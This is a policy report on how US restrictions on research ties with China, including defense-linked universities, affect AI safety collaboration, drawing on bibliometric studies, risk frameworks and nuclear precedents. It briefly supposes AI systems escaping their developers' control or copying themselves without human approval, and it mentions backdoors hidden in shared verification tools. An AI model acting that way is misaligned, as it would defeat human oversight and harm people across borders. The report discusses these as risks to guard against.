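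Aghion and colleagues compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied heavily on Europeans. They chose both groups by their papers from 2008 to 2012 and left out anyone who had worked with both regions. The groups had similar publication records before 2018, so the Europe-linked researchers give an idea of what would have happened to the others without the new American policies. The estimate is the difference between the two groups' changes:

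effect = (*A* after − *A* before) − (*E* after − *E* before)

For example, *A* could be the number of papers the America-linked researchers wrote with Americans each year, and *E* the number the Europe-linked researchers wrote with Europeans. The study also adjusted for differences in field, seniority and earlier output.

Papers with American co-authors fell by about 7%, and those in top journals by about 14%. The chance of working with a new or short-term American co-author in a given year fell by 1.8 percentage points, from 24.5%, while the chance of working with a long-standing one rose by 1.5 points. American policy therefore seems to have prevented new partnerships more than it ended old ones. Research on the safety of large language models is a young field with few long-standing partnerships, so the effect there could be larger than average.

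These figures reflect everything the US government did to discourage collaboration with China in 2018, including investigations by the National Institutes of Health, so they don't isolate the effect of the prosecutions. The study also leaves out researchers who worked with both Americans and Europeans, a group that was more productive on average, and it ends in 2021. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that a similar 2024 study by Li and Wang found a considerably smaller effect.

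Fear seems to have been part of the reason collaboration fell. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of 1,949 scientists at leading American universities. Of those who had recently done research involving China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. Their most common reason was wanting to keep their distance from Chinese colleagues because of the China Initiative. Presumably few of these scientists faced a serious risk of prosecution, but even a small risk of losing a job or going to prison is a good reason to end a collaboration.

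### Costs for American scientists

Counts of joint papers don't show when scientists keep their co-authors but change what they study. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues from 2009 to 2013. They matched them with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners were all outside China.

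To measure changes of topic, they compared the journals that each new paper cited with those the scientist had cited in an earlier five-year period:

pivot = 1 − cosine similarity

A score of 0 means the paper cites the same mix of journals as before, and 1 means no overlap. From 2019, the scientists with Chinese partners moved further from their old topics than the comparison group did. They also received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group. By the end of 2021, 92% of them were still publishing, compared with 95% of the comparison group. Those who stopped were concentrated in engineering and computing, and in mathematics and physical science.

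Changing topics seemed to help scientists keep their funding, but only in fields with little geopolitical sensitivity. In sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology and electronics, scientists who changed topics lost even more funding. Changing topics also didn't protect early-career scientists or scientists of Asian descent, whom Li and colleagues identified from their names.

The study doesn't measure whether these scientists stopped working with Chinese colleagues. It also can't show whether agencies rejected more applications or scientists applied less often. An American alignment researcher with a Beihang co-author might face the same pressures, but Li and colleagues don't report results for AI safety.

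### What the lost papers were worth

Papers with authors in both China and the U.S. tend to get more citations. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 article that supports this, *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, by AlShebli, Memon, Evans and Rahwan. Wagner's figures show a similar gap for China's research as a whole. From 2018 to 2022, its international papers received 1.72 to 1.86 times as many citations as the world average for their field and year. Its domestic papers received 0.85 times the average in 2018 and only reached about 1.01 around 2025.

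Selection probably explains part of the gap. Strong researchers find foreign partners more easily, and they may save their best ideas for joint projects. An outstanding student from Harbin is more likely than an average one to be invited to work with a group at Berkeley, and might have written a highly cited paper at home too. Researchers on a joint paper also have friends and colleagues in two countries who may cite it. We therefore can't conclude that pairing an average researcher from China with one from the United States would nearly double their citations.

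Aghion and colleagues avoid much of this selection problem by following the same people over time. Researchers who had relied on American co-authors lost about 6% of their yearly citations and 9% of their papers in top journals. The new co-authors they found elsewhere had weaker publication records. The loss of top-journal papers was about four times the loss expected if each American had contributed only an equal share of a joint paper. This suggests that many of the Americans were hard to replace, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole citation gap.

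China as a whole lost less research than one might expect from these figures, because most Chinese papers never had an American co-author. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the loss was only about 4% across all journals, but that Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021, instead of 60,000, if the collaborations had continued.

### Papers with defense-linked partners

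Several organizations have counted joint papers with China's defense-linked institutions. Besides its American report, Strider published a British one, *From Innovation to Weaponisation*. CRSI, which also compiled the list of defense laboratories, published *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026), based on a search for American papers written with those laboratories. MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, published *AI entanglements* in 2023, the only one of the four reports limited to AI.

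| Count | Chinese partners | Subject and period | Papers | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strider, United States | Seven Sons | Science, engineering and medicine, 2017 to March 2025 | 19,767 | Modest fall since 2019 for all defense-linked partners |
| Strider, Britain | More than 50 defense-linked institutions | Science, engineering and medicine, 2020 to August 2025 | Over 8,000 | Steady, with a slight fall from 2024 |
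| Stoff and colleagues | 45 defense laboratories | Science and engineering, January 2019 to July 2025 | 1,793 | Modest fall in 2024 |
| MERICS | Institutions run by the military or close to it | AI, 2017 to 2022 | 16,386 with European co-authors | Not given separately |

The first figure is the sum of Strider's counts for the seven universities, so a paper involving two of them appears twice. Strider emphasizes a much larger number, more than 100,000 "instances" of collaboration. An instance is one pair of authors, one from each country, on one paper, so a paper with two Americans and four researchers from Harbin counts as eight instances. Harbin Institute of Technology's 4,668 papers with American co-authors produced 22,794 instances.

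Strider calls all these partners "PLA-affiliated", but the Seven Sons, which account for about 85,000 of the instances, aren't part of the PLA. NUDT is part of the PLA and had 756 papers with American co-authors. Two military medical institutions, the PLA General Hospital and the Army Medical University, had 1,161 between them, though much of that work is presumably ordinary medicine.

British researchers wrote nearly 400 papers with NUDT from 2020, according to Strider. Their papers with all defense-linked institutions averaged more than 1,500 a year through 2024. Britain relied mainly on advice and voluntary compliance in those years, so the lack of an early fall is unsurprising. The decline in 2024 is too small and too recent to link to any one policy.

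Stoff and colleagues used the narrowest definition, counting only laboratories that China officially designates for defense and excluding papers with more than 15 authors. Stoff had earlier counted about 27,000 American papers co-written with any Chinese institution that was affiliated with the military or supported defense research. That was 15 times as many papers over a similar period.

They had expected collaboration to fall clearly in 2024 and 2025, after years of government warnings and new university security offices. They found only a modest fall in 2024, and the number of papers in the first seven months of 2025 was on pace to match 2024. They conclude that American policy isn't working and recommend that Congress pass the SAFE Research Act.

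The data don't fully support that conclusion. For most of the period, federal rules required researchers to disclose these partnerships but seldom banned them, so the results are weak evidence of how well a ban would work. There is also no comparison group to show how many joint papers there would have been under the old rules. US–China research had grown for decades, so even a flat count could mean that policy had some effect. And China is reorganizing its national laboratories, so the search may miss recent papers if researchers now list new laboratory names.

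A few people can also determine the trend. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, had the most papers in the count (88), and most came from one senior professor's long partnership with a powder metallurgy laboratory at Central South University. If that professor retired, the national count would fall noticeably without any change in policy.

Stoff and colleagues also found that 313 of the papers credited federal grants worth at least $943.5 million, nearly 72% of it from the National Science Foundation. That figure is the total value of the grants, about $3 million per paper, so it doesn't show how much money went to the joint work. The House committee's count of Pentagon-funded papers doesn't show this either.

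### European AI papers

MERICS found 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with authors in both China and Europe. Of these, 16,386 (44%) involved institutions that the military controls or has close ties to, a share MERICS describes as "roughly half". These institutions include the Seven Sons, NUDT and Xidian University, a civilian university whose computer scientists work on defense and intelligence projects. MERICS left out Tsinghua, which does military AI research, so a broader definition would give a higher figure.

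The number of joint China–Europe AI papers more than doubled between 2017 and 2021, when US–China research had already begun to decline. Their share of AI output rose from about 5% to 10% in Europe and from 11% to 21% in Britain. This fits the idea that Chinese researchers turned to Europe as working with Americans became harder. But China's AI research was growing quickly anyway, and MERICS didn't test whether individual researchers had switched partners.

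The count also ends too early to show whether European restrictions worked. It predates Canada's and the EU's latest rules, and it stops before Britain's recent guidance could have had much effect on publications.

A paper written with a university closely tied to the military can still have a civilian purpose. MERICS found many medical and environmental papers with these universities, and only seven papers in the whole collection had money from China's main program for basic defense research. Other cases are harder to defend, such as a 2022 paper on using machine learning to find buildings in satellite images, a technique that is also useful for choosing targets. A researcher at the German military's university in Munich co-wrote it with the PLA Information Engineering University.

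Some of the papers that MERICS selected as risky are close to AI safety. In the report's annex, Arcesati, Chang and colleagues (2023) classify a German paper with Shandong University, on testing neural networks automatically, as relevant to cyber operations. They classify a Spanish paper with Beihang and other Chinese institutions, on detecting attempts to fool face recognition across ethnic groups, as relevant to surveillance. A safety researcher might count both as work on robustness and fairness.

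### AI safety papers

The closest evidence on AI safety covers American researchers' collaboration with China as a whole. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American safety researchers. China was still first in 2022, the last year with complete data, although most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

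China could keep that position even if its share of American safety papers fell, as long as Britain's share stayed smaller. The number of joint papers could also rise while their share fell, because the field was growing fast. Bucknall and colleagues don't separate Beihang or NUDT from China's civilian universities, so their data can't show whether safety researchers avoided defense-linked partners after 2018.

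The other counts don't show whether collaboration on safety papers fell either. Strider and CRSI don't report safety papers separately. Arcesati and colleagues, writing for MERICS, included "AI alignment" among their search terms but don't report how many papers matched it or which of those involved defense-linked institutions.

The Seven Sons probably published few safety articles with American co-authors. By the rough estimate given earlier, they published about 76 English-language safety articles a year. If 8% of those had American co-authors, the same share as for all Chinese papers in 2021, that would be about six a year. The true number could be several times higher if safety research is more international than average. But if it is close to six, a fall to four or a rise to nine could easily be chance.

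ETO's database would allow a better estimate. Someone could count its safety articles each year that have both American co-authors and authors at the Seven Sons or NUDT, then compare the results with those for Chinese universities that the United States hasn't listed. Including European and Asian co-authors would show whether researchers had changed partners or stopped working with foreigners. Beihang's alignment survey had co-authors in New Zealand, and its safety test of DeepSeek's models had co-authors in Singapore. This would fit a change of partners, but two papers are far too few to establish a trend.

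## Do the restrictions help or harm AI safety?

The restrictions probably help in some cases and harm in others, depending on what a project would share. The case for restriction is strongest when a military-linked partner would receive private software, hands-on training or knowledge about weapons, and weakest for open research that the partner could read anyway. No study appears to have measured whether the restrictions have made AI systems safer or more dangerous, so the debate relies on general arguments and comparisons with nuclear weapons.

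### Arguments for restriction

Safety research can also make an AI system more capable, a side effect researchers call a capability externality. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment method that also improves models' performance. The problem is worse with a military partner, because reliability may be the ability its systems lack. For example, a drone that can detect when it has probably misidentified a target is both safer for bystanders and more effective as a weapon.

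For much safety research, though, the side effect is small. A test of how often a chatbot lies doesn't make the chatbot smarter, and neither does a method for proving how much computing power a company used to train it. Bucknall and colleagues note that if a project would greatly advance dangerous abilities, that could be a reason not to do it even alone. Excluding a Beihang co-author accomplishes little if the other authors then publish the method.

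Joint work can also pass on skills that never appear in papers. The sociologist Harry Collins described this in 1974 after studying British laboratories that were trying to copy a laser developed by Canadian defense researchers. None had succeeded from written sources alone. Training a large model takes similar know-how, such as recognizing early that a run is going wrong. Aghion and colleagues found that Chinese scientists struggled to replace their American co-authors, which fits this argument but isn't specific to AI.

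But software is easier to copy than a laser, and the developers of ChatBIT only had to download a model. Skills also move in both directions. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing lab, introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced machine learning everywhere. Foreign companies' ventures in China have also helped build the country's own technology industry, so both sides of the debate can cite them. The argument about skills justifies more caution about a year-long visit than about a jointly written benchmark.

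Some safety tests involve weapons knowledge. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers need to know which answers would work. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the US nuclear weapons agency and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, in a Top Secret setting. Sharing such tests with a PLA university could reveal both weapons knowledge and gaps in American safeguards. Anyone trying to build a model with a dangerous ability can also use a precise test of that ability to measure their progress.

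This argument is hard to answer for the tests themselves. Asia Society still thinks nuclear and biological risks could be among the easier subjects for early US–China exchanges, because neither government wants third parties to get such weapons. Officials could compare how they organize the testing without showing each other the questions. Many other safety tests, such as those for bias or false statements, contain nothing secret.

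A well-meaning partner may also have no control over how the results are used. NUDT's researchers work for the armed forces, and China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work. The police may be interested too, since research that makes face recognition harder to fool also makes surveillance more effective.

However, the intelligence law covers Tsinghua just as much as Beihang, so it doesn't justify singling out defense-linked universities. And if all the data and code a partner has are public, intelligence officers could download them without its help.

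### Arguments for engagement

An AI accident in one country could harm people in others. A model that escaped its developers' control could spread across borders, and a malfunctioning military system could look like a deliberate attack. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a country could benefit from giving its rivals a method that reliably stops AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, as long as sharing it doesn't reveal anything sensitive.

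The objection that more reliable AI would make the PLA a more dangerous opponent applies to fixing some failures but not others. American pilots don't benefit if Chinese missiles become harder to fool, but they do benefit if Chinese early-warning software stops reporting attacks that aren't happening. The accident argument therefore supports sharing ways to keep people in control and catch false alarms more than sharing robustness research in general. These kinds of research overlap, though, because the same method of estimating uncertainty could prevent a false alarm or help a missile choose its target.

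Supporters of engagement also argue that restricting joint work achieves little when the results are public, since NUDT can read an American alignment paper the day it appears. But if papers contain everything important, safety doesn't need joint work either. The supporters' best reply is that joint work can produce things a paper can't, such as a test that both countries trust because both helped design it. Supporters of restriction can argue that joint work passes on militarily useful skills that papers leave out, but it can pass on good safety habits too.

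Contact also helps each country see what the other is doing. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials value AI safety talks for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. But Beijing learns about American weaknesses in the same way, and a chatbot researcher at Beihang may know nothing about how the PLA tests its drones.

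Outsiders learn a good deal from publications alone. The NUDT paper, for example, showed which American models a PLA university was using. Foreigners could learn this without working with NUDT because its researchers published where foreigners would read it. Rules that push Chinese authors toward domestic journals, as the first NeurIPS rule might have done, therefore make such information harder to get, which is a drawback even for people who oppose all collaboration.

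Unclear rules also discourage lawful work. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* predicts that the Entity List will have a chilling effect because its exact limits are uncertain for a technical subject like AI. The essay doesn't measure this effect, but the survey of American scientists that Aghion and colleagues cite found similar caution.

Excess caution mostly affects people who ask a lawyer before they share anything, and a vague rule is unlikely to stop someone who intends to pass on secrets. This weakens the argument that some excess caution is acceptable because it protects secrets.

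### Four risks in four research areas

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to judge cooperation by its subject. They ask whether cooperating with a rival on a given area of safety research would:

- advance the most capable AI systems worldwide;
- improve the rival's AI relative to one's own;
- expose sensitive information about other technology, such as a country's digital infrastructure;
- give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

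The table summarizes their answers for four areas. "Cooperation" includes working separately toward an agreed goal as well as joint research.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if limited to known facts | Possible, through hardware details and inspections | Possible, through hidden flaws that fake compliance |
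| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by choice of topic | Little, though countries may bend standards in their favor |
| Infrastructure | Possible, because tools have many uses | Less likely to go unnoticed | Possible, if it builds on national systems | Possible, through misused computers or backdoors |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Possible, through ways to improve a model's performance | Depends on the subject | Low for shared benchmarks, higher for joint tests |

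Verification means checking a claim that someone has made. If a company says it trained a model on a particular dataset, a verification method would confirm or refute this, while an evaluation might try to discover what the dataset was. Checking a claim seldom teaches anyone how to build a better model. One exception is formal verification, which can reveal properties of a system that its developers didn't know about.

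The main danger in working together on verification is that partners may learn sensitive information. For example, inspectors who count the chips in a data center may also learn about its security systems. A partner could also hide a flaw in the verification software that lets it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

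Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule for what to do when a model becomes too dangerous. They mostly record what both countries already know, so neither has to reveal a new method. Their weakness is that governments may promote standards that favor their own companies, and the science may suffer.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because computers bought for safety experiments can train any model. Evaluations can also improve a rival's models, because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a system. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" is useful in testing, but it also improves answers on many tasks. Some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

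Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier areas for cooperation, though they don't advise against the other two. They compare only the risks, so an area could rank well even if cooperation on it did little for safety.

### Defense-affiliated partners

The paper considers rival countries but doesn't single out military-linked institutions. Some of the answers change if the partner is Beihang or NUDT.

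Protocols still look like the safest area for cooperation. An American group and NUDT could agree on what counts as an AI incident without either learning much about the other's weapons. Sharing incident reports is more sensitive, because a report that a drone misread its orders reveals that the drone exists and how to confuse it.

Work on verification carries greater risks and greater possible benefits. A PLA engineer has more reason than a civilian professor to study a data center's weak points or to hide a flaw in the tools. But an agreement on military AI would have to cover the PLA's own systems, and the PLA is unlikely to trust tools that its experts never examined. Limiting the work to published research on the mathematics of verification, without visits to American data centers, would avoid most of the danger.

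Sharing computing looks riskier with a military partner. Bucknall and colleagues think it is unlikely to give a rival a large hidden advantage, because partners can see how others use a shared system. But a military laboratory could use the shared computers to learn how to train a model, then use that knowledge on its own computers. This concern doesn't apply to free software such as Inspect, the British government's program for testing models, which anyone can already download.

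A military-linked partner changes the risk most for evaluations. A study of what fools an image-recognition system may look harmless with a civilian partner, because it involves no secrets and doesn't advance frontier models. The same study could help make weapons if the partner works on camouflage or targeting. The framework covers this case only if a small improvement to an existing weapon counts as a strategic gain, and most of the paper's examples concern large general-purpose models. A benchmark for false or biased chatbot answers remains low-risk with either partner.

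### Nuclear precedents

Bucknall and colleagues cite several cases of rivals cooperating on dangerous technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons.

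Most alignment methods aren't much like these locks, which don't make a bomb more powerful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model more useful. The United States also shared the designs without doing joint research, so the case is a better argument for publishing safety methods than for co-authoring papers.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a closer precedent for joint work. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped their governments agree on how to verify a limit on the size of tests. Many of the scientists worked at weapons laboratories, so a ban on defense-affiliated partners would have excluded people who knew how to make the measurements.

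But the two governments ran that experiment and negotiated what each side could see. An American professor who emails a colleague in Harbin has no such protection. Instruments can also measure the size of an explosion, while researchers have no comparable measure of whether a model is aligned.

American and Chinese nuclear laboratories held an exchange in the 1990s on subjects such as arms-control verification and protecting nuclear material. It ended late in the decade, amid American accusations that China had stolen weapons designs. Military-linked laboratories in the two countries can therefore work together on safety, but a spy scandal may end the exchange even if their joint work caused no leak.

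The Open Skies Treaty shows how rivals can limit what they reveal. It let countries fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory, with sensors limited to an agreed resolution. For AI, a monitoring device might similarly report only how much computing power a data center uses. Such devices are at an early stage and would have to resist tampering by the host country. These arrangements can also collapse. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia left in 2021.

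### Channels that avoid joint research

Open publication has produced some of the clearest results. In 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. According to AI Frontiers, the lab used Inspect, a British government tool, for its testing. The state-backed lab could thus adopt the tool without a joint project.

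This channel works only if people keep publishing. Asia Society cites reports that in June 2026 American officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main group for testing advanced models, to pause publishing its evaluations. The June executive order also calls for a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The government has good reasons to keep such a benchmark secret, but foreign safety researchers will not learn anything from it.

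The International AI Safety Report gives governments a shared summary of the evidence. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the May 2024 interim version, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. The report reviews existing research, so contributors don't have to reveal secrets. It doesn't produce new safety methods, and governments don't have to act on it.

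The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Chinese and Western scientists together unofficially. Their joint statements include one from Beijing in 2024 that called for limits on AI systems that copy themselves or help people build weapons of mass destruction. At a meeting in Venice later that year, participants identified verification as an area for cooperation. They can speak more freely than diplomats but can't commit their governments to anything.

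The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition that mainly represents China abroad. It brings together Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several government-linked research groups. Some of its members test advanced models, but the association itself doesn't.

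The association had produced little by the second half of 2025. It had held panels with foreign experts at a Shanghai conference and reissued Chinese companies' safety commitments with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek had signed the original commitments but not the new version. AI Frontiers found that the association had no dedicated staff or budget. It still gives foreigners a formal way to reach senior Chinese experts, although technical exchanges with one member, the Beijing Academy, are harder because it is on the Entity List.

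**Government talks.** The US and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls the results "modest". The most important was an agreement that November between Presidents Biden and Xi not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Asia Society says the Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, partly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it.

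In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first session took place that September during trade talks in the United States. Officials kept chip export controls out of the discussion, Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

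Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) noted that a summit in Washington later that month ended without a formal AI agreement. But the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) said the Chinese statement gave few details.

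An incident channel is a protocol, so it fits Bucknall and colleagues' advice. The next item on the agenda, exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, is harder. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States expected such an exchange, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The United States and China could probably compare general procedures safely, but not their most effective testing techniques.

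Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent then announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent sometimes limited this to "major" military actions, which would leave out many smaller uses of drones. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quoted Xi's more general call for AI to remain under human control. It isn't clear whether a separate expert session took place in November, or how either country would check that the other kept its promise.

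The scientific dialogues and China's association mostly involve civilian experts, and the Treasury leads the American side of the government talks. Yet some of the most relevant knowledge is in defense-linked institutions. Asia Society identifies the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, as important sources of expertise, but it doubts that the agency should join the first talks, because of its intelligence role.

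China's safety association includes one body with military ties, the China Center for Information Industry Development. The center is under the same ministry as the Seven Sons, and its work includes testing and other services for the military industry. Singer and colleagues call it the association's most surprising member and suggest it may be there mainly to provide administrative support.

How much this omission matters depends on the type of accident. The people who most need good safety practices to keep a general-purpose model from escaping human control probably work at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and civilian channels can reach them. Preventing a drone or warning system from starting a war by mistake depends mainly on people who work for the PLA and its contractors. Inviting a NUDT professor to an academic conference might not help much with this, because the professor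 couldn't discuss classified systems. Talks between the two militaries seem a better route. At the September summit, the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications.

Some restrictions also affect civilians who take part in these dialogues. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Her center is on the Pentagon's section 1286 list, but the funding ban doesn't stop Americans from meeting its staff.

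### Exemptions for safety research

Governments could exempt safety research from some of the restrictions. No one appears to have published a detailed proposal to do this for the Entity List or the Pentagon's funding ban, but American export law has two exemptions that could serve as models.

After the Commerce Department listed Huawei in 2019, American engineers weren't sure what they could say at technical standards meetings that Huawei attended, and some held back. In 2020 the department allowed them to share certain technology with Huawei for developing standards, and in 2022 it extended the permission to other listed organizations. A similar rule could cover AI safety protocols, such as a common format for incident reports.

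BIS also controls some technology for breaking into computers but makes an exception for information exchanged to report and fix vulnerabilities. A similar exception for AI could let an American researcher warn a listed Chinese university about a dangerous flaw in its model and share details too risky to publish. BIS would have to state that the exception covers listed institutions, because an exception to one export control doesn't automatically lift the Entity List's restrictions.

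One objection is that anyone can call their work safety research. A laboratory could truthfully describe improving target recognition as robustness research, or making a drone follow orders more closely as alignment research. Researchers would have a strong incentive to use the label if it let them avoid a license or keep a grant.

Officials could reduce this problem by listing what people may share instead of exempting a whole field. The list might include incident definitions, reports of flaws and tests of chatbot honesty, but exclude model weights, chips and image recognition. A short list would be harder to abuse, though it would leave out some useful work.

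They could also require researchers to publish everything. For export controls, this would make the exemption nearly pointless, because the fundamental research exclusion already covers work that researchers intend to publish. The exemption would matter mainly for material too dangerous to release, such as a model deliberately trained to deceive people. Officials would be most reluctant to let a military university have such material.

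An exemption for open research would be more useful in grant rules, which restrict joint projects even when all the results are public. For example, a standing waiver of the Pentagon's section 1286 ban for published work on verification would save researchers from requesting a waiver for each grant. A listed university would gain little from the joint work that it couldn't later read in the published results.

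Clearer guidance might help even without a new exemption. BIS could publish examples of permitted discussions between Americans and listed universities about jailbreaks, evaluations or unpublished code. A clarification was enough to end IEEE's dispute over Huawei.
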